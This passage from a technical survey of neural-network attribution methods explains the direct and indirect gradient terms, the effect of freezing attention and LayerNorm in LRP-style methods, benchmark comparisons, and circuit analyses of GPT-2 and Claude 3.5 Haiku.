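If the indirect term causes the trouble, a designer can try to remove it during training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the model $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$, in which a network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$. They point out that without further constraints it is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They also allow the model to weight a few learned concepts $h(x)$, such as diagonal strokes in handwritten digits, in place of the raw features:

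$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x).$$

To the usual training loss they add $\lambda$ times the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x)\big\|,$$

where $J_x^h$ is the derivative of the concepts with respect to the raw input and the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here $\theta^\top J_x^h$ is the direct term, so subtracting it from the total gradient leaves the indirect term, $\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$. With raw features, $J_x^h$ is the identity matrix and the penalty is simply the size of $\nabla f - \theta$.

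Reducing the penalty limits which functions the model can represent. If the features are raw, the intercept is constant and the indirect term is zero everywhere, the output must change at a constant rate along any straight line from the origin. If the function is also smooth at the origin, it must be linear. A smooth non-linear model of this form therefore cannot have zero penalty everywhere, and a very large $\lambda$ pushes the network towards ordinary linear regression.

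Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported that the penalty lowered test accuracy only slightly on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, from 99.11 percent without it to 98.7 percent at $\lambda = 1$, the strongest setting they tried. They also measured stability, or how little the coefficients change between similar inputs. On data about criminal reoffending and breast cancer, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as $\lambda$ increased, although some penalty often improved accuracy as well.

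Their test of whether the coefficients reflect true importance is weaker evidence. They remove a feature or concept by setting its coefficient to zero, which leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The summed score then falls by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, whatever the size of the indirect term, so the test cannot detect whether the feature or concept influences the other coefficients.

### One function with several splits

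The coefficients may also differ between two models that make identical predictions. For example, one network can compute $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with $\beta_1 = x_2$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, another can use $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = x_1$, and a third can divide the product equally. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, all three output 6. Each cell below lists the number for $x_1$ and then the number for $x_2$.

| Coefficients | Direct terms | Indirect terms | Total gradient | Gradient × Input, frozen coefficients |
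|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1 = x_2,\ \beta_2 = 0$ | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 0 |
| $\beta_1 = 0,\ \beta_2 = x_1$ | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 6 |
| $\beta_1 = \tfrac12x_2,\ \beta_2 = \tfrac12x_1$ | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

The function and its total gradient are the same in every row, but the direct and indirect terms swap between the first network and the second. The first network's coefficients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, and the second's attribute it all to $x_2$. Conservation does not rule out either one, because the contributions sum to 6 in all three cases. Adding $c\,x_2$ to $\beta_1$ and subtracting $c\,x_1$ from $\beta_2$ leaves the function unchanged for any number $c$, so a direct term can take any value.

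The split therefore depends on how a network computes its function. The two networks do behave differently when an analyst holds the coefficients at their old values. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 then raises the first network's output to 9 and leaves the second's at 6. When the coefficients can change as usual, both outputs rise to 9. The direct term correctly predicts how each network responds when the coefficients are fixed, but it is not evidence about which of the two features matters more in the data.

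The interaction itself does not depend on the choice of coefficients, provided the analyst computes it from the whole function. Its strength is the rate at which the slope for one feature changes with the other:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \eta}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial\beta_j}{\partial x_k} + \frac{\partial\beta_k}{\partial x_j} + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial^2\beta_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}.$$

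For $x_1x_2$, the full expression equals 1 in all three networks, while $\partial\beta_1/\partial x_2$ alone is 1, 0 or 0.5. A single coefficient's gradient can also suggest an interaction that does not exist. Richman and Wüthrich warn that their model could learn $\beta_1 = x_2/x_1$, which makes $\beta_1x_1$ equal to $x_2$. This coefficient depends on both features, but the function depends only on $x_2$, so the full expression is zero.

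Richman and Wüthrich report no such cases in their tests and suggest that the form of the model largely keeps training from producing them. Their results on synthetic data support this for terms that involve a single feature. For products of features, they acknowledge that the model can assign the credit in more than one way.

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, found a much more serious failure in the design of Kadra and colleagues. Their first example is the function $x_1 + 3x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$. The natural coefficients are 1 and 3, but coefficients of 7 and 0 give the same output of 14. With 7 and 0, the direct terms are 7 and 0, the indirect terms are −6 and 3, and only their sums equal the true slopes.

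They attribute part of the problem to a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which Kadra and colleagues use to keep the coefficients small. In this illustration the sum is 7 for coefficients of 7 and 0, 4 for 1 and 3, and 3.5 for 0 and 3.5. The penalty for producing a given output is smallest when all the weight is on the largest feature, and the intercept counts as a feature of size 1.

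This matches their experiment. They trained the model on the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with a little noise and examined one test row, where $x_1$ was −0.10 and $x_2$ was −0.33. Both features were smaller than 1 in size, and the network put nearly all of the prediction into the intercept. Its coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, while the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905. The predictions were still almost as accurate as the noise allowed, so their accuracy did not reveal that the coefficients were useless as slopes. LocalGLMnet has a constant intercept and no such penalty, which may explain why Richman and Wüthrich saw nothing similar.

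As a remedy, Hammer and colleagues first consider penalizing the squared difference between the coefficients and the total gradient, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do. They reject this because it requires differentiating a derivative during training, and because the gradient of a deep network can fluctuate over tiny distances. Instead, they take the linear model generated for one row, apply it to artificial rows between that row and its neighbours, and penalize the squared difference between its predictions and the full model's. These predictions differ only because the full model's coefficients and intercept change from row to row, so the penalty is a finite-step version of penalizing the indirect term.

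With this penalty, the coefficients for the same test row were 0.656 and 0.913, and the error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. Across seven real datasets, the average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, rose from 0.808 to 0.818, but the area fell on two of the datasets, from 0.787 to 0.752 in the worse case. The penalty only encourages the match, although Hammer and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing faithful explanations. They choose the penalty's strength by balancing fidelity against accuracy.

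Because the intercept can vary, this design is not limited to linear functions. For $x_1x_2$, it can use the coefficients $x_2$ and $x_1$ with an intercept of $-x_1x_2$. The indirect term is then zero and each coefficient equals the true slope. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3, however, the two features contribute 6 each and the intercept contributes −6, so the coefficients measure sensitivity correctly but no longer divide the output between the features. Hammer and colleagues leave a fair division of such interactions to future work. Another approach is to restrict the architecture. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken, 2026) adapts a transformer for tables so that it can identify the effect of each feature even when features interact.

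## Attribution methods that keep only the direct term

RETAIN and the tabular models hold their weights fixed so that each feature's contribution is one summand of the prediction. Several attribution methods for transformers likewise freeze attention, which discards the indirect term, and then multiply the gradient by the input. The main argument for freezing attention is conservation, the requirement that the scores of all features sum to the output.

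### Why the indirect term breaks the sum

In the example with features 2, 1 and 0, each number is both the feature's score and its value, and the output is 1.575. Multiplying the total gradients by the features gives Gradient × Input scores of 1.896, 0.104 and 0, which sum to 2.000. Multiplying the direct terms by the features gives 1.330, 0.245 and 0, which sum exactly to the output.

The indirect terms account for the excess of 0.424. In this example the indirect term for $x_j$ is $a_j(x_j - y)$, so the indirect scores sum to

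$$\sum_j x_j\,a_j\,(x_j - y) = \sum_j a_j x_j^2 - y^2,$$

which is the variance of the values under the attention weights.

The sum of all Gradient × Input scores measures how fast the output grows when all the features grow in proportion. If the features rise by 1 percent, to 2.02, 1.01 and 0, and the attention weights stay fixed, the output also rises by 1 percent, or 0.016. In the running model, the gaps between the attention scores also widen, so softmax moves weight towards the largest feature and the output rises by 0.020. The additional rise is a real response to the change in the input, but no part of the original output of 1.575 corresponds to it.

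Gradient × Input can also understate the output. Suppose each feature's score is the negative of its value, so that the smallest feature gets the most weight. The output is then 0.425, while the Gradient × Input scores sum to 0.000. An analyst who compared attention heads of these two kinds by their total scores would conclude that the second kind contributes nothing.

However, the total gradient also satisfies conservation if rescaling the whole input leaves every attention weight unchanged, because the indirect scores then sum to zero. For example, if each weight is the feature divided by the sum of the features, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the output is 1.667. The direct scores are 1.333, 0.333 and 0, and the Gradient × Input scores are 1.556, 0.111 and 0. Both sets of scores sum to 1.667, so conservation can't be used to choose between them.

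Conservation is therefore a weak requirement by itself, since multiplying the three original scores by 1.575/2.000 would also satisfy it. The better reason to use the direct term is that each direct score equals a quantity that the model adds up. The equality is exact when everything after the weighting is linear and adds no constant. In a deep network, exactness also requires changes to other layers.

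### The conservation equation for an attention head

Ali and colleagues worked out how much an attention head adds to or removes from the sum of the scores. Their derivation allows the queries to come from a second sequence of tokens $x'_t$, as they do when a translation model attends to the source sentence. Let $o$ be the output the analyst wants to explain, $y_t$ the head's result for query $t$ and $R$ the Gradient × Input score of a vector. The paper treats the value matrix as part of the next layer, so the head averages the tokens themselves. The equation is

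$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_t R(x'_t) = \sum_t R(y_t) + 2\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_t(s_t, x)^\top\,\frac{\partial o}{\partial y_t}.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_t(s_t, x)$ is the attention-weighted covariance between the tokens' attention scores for query $t$ and their vectors. The last term is positive if high-scoring tokens tend to push the output up and negative if they tend to push it down. Ali and colleagues conclude that Gradient × Input can over- or underrepresent some heads in the explanation.

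The factor of 2 arises because the key and query routes each contribute the covariance once. The self-attention example with tokens 2, 1 and 0 confirms this. With the middle token as the query, the total derivatives were 0.948, 0.528 and −0.052. Multiplying each derivative by its token and adding the results gives 2.424, which exceeds the output of 1.575 by twice the variance of 0.424. The variance appeared only once in the simpler example because each score was the feature itself, not the product of a query and a key.

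Ali and colleagues state the equation assuming that the scores and the tokens both have a weighted average of zero, but this assumption is unnecessary. Their appendix gives the two extra terms as the weighted averages of $(s - \bar s)\,x$ and $s\,(x - \bar x)$, where bars denote weighted averages. Each equals the covariance even when neither average is zero, because subtracting the average from one factor is enough.

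### LayerNorm

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, causes a more severe loss. Its divisor is the standard deviation of its input, with a small constant $\epsilon$ under the root to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the sum remains. Individual scores can still be large, but they cancel almost completely because rescaling a normalisation layer's input hardly changes its output.

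If a LayerNorm directly precedes attention, rescaling the LayerNorm's input changes neither the attention weights nor the values. The scores that pass back through both layers therefore sum to nearly zero, whether or not attention is frozen. Restoring the sum requires freezing the LayerNorm's divisor as well as attention.

Ali and colleagues freeze both. Their method belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start with the output and divide it among the inputs of each layer in turn, usually in proportion to what each input contributed. For an attention head with weights $p_{ti}$, the rule is

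$$R(x_i) = \sum_t \frac{x_i\,p_{ti}}{\sum_k x_k\,p_{tk}}\,R(y_t).$$

Detaching the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor, then computing ordinary Gradient × Input, gives the same scores as this rule, so a programmer doesn't need to code the rule itself. Detaching was also slightly faster in the reported measurements, at 0.012 seconds per example against 0.017, because the backward pass has fewer steps.

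Under this rule, a token receives credit only through its value. In self-attention, every token can still receive credit, because each has a value. But when the queries come from a separate sequence, that sequence receives no credit from the layer, even though it determines where the layer attends.

To check conservation, Ali and colleagues plotted the summed scores against the output for a sentiment model and a handwritten-digit classifier. With both parts frozen, the sums nearly matched the output. They attribute the remaining gap to constant biases, which don't belong to any feature. The sums from ordinary Gradient × Input were much further from the output, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it.

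### How much freezing attention improves the scores

Conservation does not guarantee that the scores rank features well, so Ali and colleagues tested the rankings too. For text, they started from a sequence of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens from highest score to lowest. They recorded the probability of the correct class at each step and used the area under the resulting curve as the activation score. A higher value means the method ranked the important tokens near the top. They did the same with the nodes of graphs representing molecules (BACE) and digit images (MNIST).

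| Data | Gradient × Input | Attention frozen | LayerNorm frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
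| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S dialogue | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine dialogue | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Most of the improvement comes from freezing LayerNorm. Freezing both LayerNorm and attention raises the average score by 0.055. Freezing attention contributes 0.009 of this if attention is frozen first and 0.006 if it is frozen after LayerNorm, or between 11 and 16 percent of the total. Freezing attention alone lowered the score on IMDB and made practically no difference on BACE and MNIST.

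Adding frozen attention to frozen LayerNorm helped on all nine datasets, though by only 0.001 on two of them. In a second test, Ali and colleagues removed the tokens with the smallest scores first and measured the squared change in the model's raw output, where a smaller change is better. Freezing attention alone improved results on six datasets and worsened them on three. With LayerNorm already frozen, freezing attention again improved results on all nine, and on SST-2 the squared change fell from 1.78 to 1.56.

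These results support freezing attention as part of the combined method, but they give much stronger evidence for the LayerNorm rule. Citing the combined method's whole gain as evidence against the indirect term would therefore overstate that evidence. Both tests also rerun the model with attention free to change, so they do not directly measure the shares that a conservative method is meant to compute.

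Ali and colleagues used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model already trained to classify film reviews. They scored names by their contribution to the difference between the positive and negative outputs. Male and female names had similar distributions of scores. The names "lee", "barry" and "coen" contributed most to a positive classification, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the most negative. Because the method freezes attention, a name's score leaves out its effect on how much the model attends to the other words. The method could therefore miss a bias that works by shifting attention, for instance away from praise when a certain name is present.

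### Assigning credit through the softmax

Unlike methods that freeze attention, AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also credits inputs for their effect on the attention weights. The argument for this is that freezing attention shows which values the model combined but leaves out how it selected them. If a verb's position finds its subject by matching a query to a key, that match is part of the reason for the prediction.

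As Arras and colleagues describe it, AttnLRP splits the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two. It then uses Gradient × Input to pass the weights' credit through the softmax to the scores. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP again gives half the credit to each.

In the example with features 2, 1 and 0, the values receive 0.665, 0.122 and 0, which add up to half the output. The weights receive the other half, 0.788, but only 0.212 of this passes through the softmax to the scores, split into 0.283, −0.070 and 0. The features end up with 0.948, 0.052 and 0, which sum to 1.000 instead of the full output of 1.575.

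Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule does not preserve the sum. They justify this by noting that softmax produces positive weights even when all the scores are zero. One can treat these weights as a constant that the layer supplies, like a bias, and assign the missing credit to it. This convention is coherent, but it means AttnLRP does not divide the whole output among the features, even in a model with no bias terms.

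Arras and colleagues compared the two approaches on their subject-verb agreement task. They built a set of about 29,000 examples and treated the verb's subject as the correct answer. The table gives the share of correctly predicted examples in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Both LRP versions freeze normalisation and use the same rule for activation functions.

| Model | Gradient × Input | LRP with frozen attention | AttnLRP | Random scores |
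|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.212 | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.321 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.377 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did better than frozen attention on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which also treats the attention weights as constants, had the highest scores on GPT-2, 0.867 and 0.885. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family, since the architectures share most of their components.

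The large gaps on Llama count against any general claim that the indirect term only adds noise. But the comparison does not isolate that term, because AttnLRP also halves the credit for values. A residual connection passes its credit on in full, so halving the credit that goes through attention changes the balance between a token's own position and the tokens it attends to. Testing a version that halves the credit for values but passes none back through the softmax would separate the two effects. Two of the five people who ran the comparison, Lapuschkin and Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP, although the GPT-2 results do not favour their method.

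Scores also depend on which word the test treats as the correct answer. A model may predict the right verb from cues other than the subject, and a method that accurately reported those cues would score lower. Annotation errors can also distort scores. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier version of this test had marked the wrong word as the subject in many multi-clause sentences. On a measure based on the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with that version and 0.81 with the corrected data.

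Gradient × Input performed close to chance on GPT-2, while both LRP versions performed far above it. Most of the improvement over the ordinary gradient therefore does not depend on whether attention stays fixed. This fits the ablation by Ali and colleagues, in which LayerNorm mattered most.

### Results on images

DAVE, the vision method that drops operator variation from every layer, also beats the ordinary gradient by a wide margin on the grid pointing game (GridPG). In this test, Wróbel and colleagues placed four images from different classes in a two-by-two grid, computed the attribution for one class and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the matching image. Evenly spread attribution would score 25 percent.

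| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

The four columns are vision transformers of similar size, trained differently. SmoothGrad averages the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Chefer-LRP weights the attention maps by their gradients. DAVE's lead over AttnLRP ranges from 1.8 percentage points on ViT-B to 13.8 on DINO-B. A second measure is the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object. DAVE led on this measure for three of the models, but on ViT-B it came third and Chefer-LRP came first.

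Besides dropping operator variation, DAVE averages its maps over 50 copies of each image, which it randomly flips, rotates by up to 20 degrees, shifts by up to a tenth of the image's size and mixes with noise. AttnLRP had no such averaging in this comparison, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping operator variation. The dropped term also includes changes in LayerNorm and the activation gates, so a test that did isolate it would still not test attention alone.

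Wróbel and colleagues do not report that test. In their appendix, they measure how many copies the average needs and how strongly the models respond to rotation and noise, but they give no localization score for a version that averages the full gradient in the same way, or for one that drops operator variation without averaging. They show the intermediate maps only as pictures, for a few images, and the map without averaging still has a visible grid pattern.

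In the paper, SmoothGrad scored within two points of Gradient × Input on every model, so averaging the full gradient over noise makes little difference here. The remaining possible explanations are the dropped term, the averaging over flips, rotations and shifts, or the combination of the two.

The other result comes from B-cos transformers, which replace the usual linear layers so that the matrix the network applies to an input can serve as its explanation. This built-in explanation is close to DAVE without the averaging. On one such model, Gradient × Input scored 55.71 in the grid test, the built-in explanation 79.67 and DAVE 84.00. On a second, the scores were 55.38, 87.66 and 88.43. The built-in explanation therefore achieved most of DAVE's gain over Gradient × Input without any averaging. This is the paper's best quantitative evidence that dropping operator variation helps, but it may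 not carry over to standard transformers, because B-cos networks have additional multipliers that depend on the input and are designed to suit this kind of explanation.

In a more direct comparison, *Playing the Network Backward* reports that restoring the full gradient through attention worsened localization. However, its value-only rule treats the attention product and the value matrix as a single step, and the full gradient replaces that whole step. The comparison also uses the settings that gave the best localization. The drop may therefore have causes besides the gradient path through the softmax.

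### Independent benchmarks

Most of these comparisons come from people who were proposing one of the methods. Independent benchmarks are rarer, and the broadest recent one does not settle the matter. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight vision models under fixed conditions. It included Gradient × Input and AttnLRP but no method that freezes attention. It applied AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16, and treated the method as undefined for the other six.

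The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the architecture, as it did in the language-model comparison. A method that performs best on ViT-B may therefore do worse than others on a transformer that attends within small windows or uses no softmax.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that a box around the object is a poor test of precise localization. Methods in the Grad-CAM family, which produce coarse heat maps from late layers, scored highest on the box-based measure for most models. Tests with exact object outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the box measure reaching its ceiling. DAVE's second measure also relies on boxes, so small differences on it are weak evidence of which method finds the right pixels. A common measure of how well attributions predict changes in the output barely distinguished the methods.

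### What Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights

The choice between the direct term and the total gradient also affects an older debate about whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Jain and Wallace argued that the weights cannot, partly because they correlated only weakly with gradients computed with attention frozen. They froze attention so that each word would keep the weight shown in the heat map.

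The choice is reasonable for this purpose, since a heat map shows one fixed set of weights. But it means that the correlations compare a word's attention weight only with the size of its effect through the values, not with the model's full sensitivity to that word.

A recurrent encoder weakens the link between a word's attention weight and its direct term because it mixes the words before the attention layer. For example, if a model sums two positions with attention weights 0.1 and 0.9, position 1 might contain only the first word, while position 2 contains 0.9 times the first word plus 0.1 times the second. The direct term is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for the first word and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Even with the attention weights frozen, the first word has the larger direct term but the smaller weight.

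Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause. Across their tasks, which also included news, medical records and question answering, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in the recurrent models and from 0.48 to 0.84 in the models without mixing. The low correlations are therefore evidence against reading the weight on a position as the importance of the word there, but weaker evidence that the weights misrepresent how the model combines the positions.

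Freezing attention probably did not cause the disagreement. Jain and Wallace also deleted each word in turn and recomputed the prediction, letting attention adjust. The resulting changes correlated about as weakly with the attention weights, averaging 0.30 on IMDB compared with 0.37 for the frozen gradients. Deleting a word is a much larger change than the small step behind a gradient, so this test does not isolate the effect of freezing attention. Correlations with the total gradient would isolate it, but the paper does not report them.

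In another experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the encoded words fixed and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. The indirect term multiplies the output's response to each weight by that weight's response to the input. Where shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction, the first factor is probably small, so the direct term may be close to the total gradient. But shuffling changed the prediction substantially for medical records that the model labelled as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telling words decide those cases. A gradient that ignores shifts in attention could miss much of the model's response there.

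## What the indirect term shows about how language models work

Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment showed that some predictions depend heavily on where a model attends. Later studies of language models have traced how particular words control where those models attend.

### How a repeated name redirects attention

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, solves it. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

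At the last word, "to", three heads in late layers attend to the names and copy what they attend to into the prediction. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To check the copying, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95 percent of cases, against less than 20 percent for an average head. The name movers would therefore copy "John" as readily as "Mary", and the choice between the two depends on the heads' attention weights. Their average weight on the correct name was 0.59.

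The second "John" determines where that weight goes. Heads in earlier layers detect that the name has occurred before and write this information at the second "John". Four other heads, the S-Inhibition heads, move the information to the last position, "to", from which they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. The information then enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to the first "John".

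In the two-layer calculation, this route corresponds to the product $I_2D_1$. The influence of the second "John" passes through the values of one layer and then changes the attention weights of a later one. Freezing attention removes that product. The direct term would still include the contribution of "Mary", whose value the name movers copy, but it would leave out the effect of the second "John" on how strongly they attend to "Mary".

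Wang and colleagues tested the route with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only in the input to a chosen part of the model. They took the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with three unrelated names and inserted them only into the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell.

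In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues examined the two signals that the S-Inhibition heads write. One identifies the repeated name, and the other identifies the position of its first occurrence. The researchers built sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name, then inserted the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The table gives the resulting difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

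| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting both signals made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", and the name movers attended to the first "John". Position matters more than the name itself, since inverting the position signal lowers the difference by about 4.6 and inverting the name signal lowers it by about 2. This experiment recomputed everything after the S-Inhibition heads, so its numbers may include effects that bypass the name movers' queries. The path-patching experiment is better evidence for the query route.

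All of these replace whole vectors with vectors from other sentences, so they are finite changes. They show that the second "John" acts through attention, but they don't measure the indirect term, which could be much smaller at the original sentence if softmax is nearly flat there.

Wang and colleagues also inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that the correct name appeared twice as well. The additional "Mary" gives the name movers another copy of the right answer, yet the probability of "Mary" fell from 0.49 to 0.36, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened in only 0.4 percent of cases. These results fit the idea that the model steers attention away from repeated names, although Wang and colleagues say they do not fully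 understand the mechanism in these longer passages.

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead. A small effect from removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head did little in the original run. Similarly, a feature with a close substitute can have a near-zero score derivative.

### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

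Wang and colleagues traced this mechanism by hand, one group of heads at a time. An attribution graph automates much of that work. Its nodes are mostly features (here, internal directions that tend to respond to a recognisable concept). Its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones.

The feed-forward blocks are the first obstacle, because they mix many features non-linearly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaces each block with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the block's output using only a few active features at a time. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines how strongly it responds, and an output direction, which it adds to the token's vector. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product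 of its output direction with the later feature's input direction.

Attention heads carry contributions between positions. If $f$ is the input direction of a feature at position $t$, the contribution of the vector $x_s$ at position $s$ through one head is

$$p_{ts}\; f \cdot (W_{OV}\,x_s),$$

where $p_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes its output. With $p_{ts}$ fixed, this is linear in $x_s$, so the contribution divides exactly among the features that make up $x_s$.

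Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They define the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation, with the attention weights, normalisation divisors and outputs of the feed-forward blocks held fixed. Each edge is thus a Gradient × Input score with frozen attention, and the edges into a feature sum to its total input.

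If attention could change, an edge could not represent the contribution of a single feature. A feature in the query raises an attention score only if the key contains a matching feature, so the effect of each depends on the other. Dividing this joint effect between them would pose the same problem as dividing $x_1x_2$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Softmax also makes each attention weight depend on the scores at every other position.

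The drawback is that the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show how the model found that word, although the repeated "Aunt" makes "Sally" the right continuation.

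The omission is worse when the model has to choose between options. When asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to features on and just after the "B" in the list. The graph leaves out the key step of identifying 1945 as correct.

In another example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by changing attention, which their method cannot show. They report many prompts for which fixed attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". Dunefsky and colleagues also list fixed attention as a limitation of their own method.

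### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation by working with attention scores, the numbers before softmax. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by an activation. Let the vector at the query's position be $\sum_i \alpha_i u_i$ and the vector at the key's position be $\sum_j \gamma_j w_j$, where $u_i$ and $w_j$ are directions and $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are activations. The score is a dot product, so it expands into a sum over pairs:

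$$s = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\,\gamma_j\,\frac{(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K w_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The autoencoder does not reproduce the vectors perfectly, so the full expansion also includes bias and error terms, which make the sum equal the attention score exactly.

Kamath and colleagues used a prompt that mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". They found two strong pairs of query-side and key-side features. A query-side "Mary" feature matched a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matched the same feature on the key side. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak.

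Suppose the query-side activations are 2 for "Mary" and 1 for the aunt feature, and the key-side activations at "Sue" are 1 for "after Mary" and 2 for the aunt feature. Suppose also that the four dot products, divided by $\sqrt d$, are 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, but they have the reported pattern.

| Query-side feature | "After Mary" in the key | Aunt or uncle's name in the key |
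|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Aunt or uncle's name | 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |

The score for "Sue" is 5.0, and its weight also depends on the competing scores. If the only competitor is the first "Mary", which has the aunt feature at the same strength but doesn't follow another "Mary", the competing score is 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8. Softmax then gives "Sue" a weight of 0.961.

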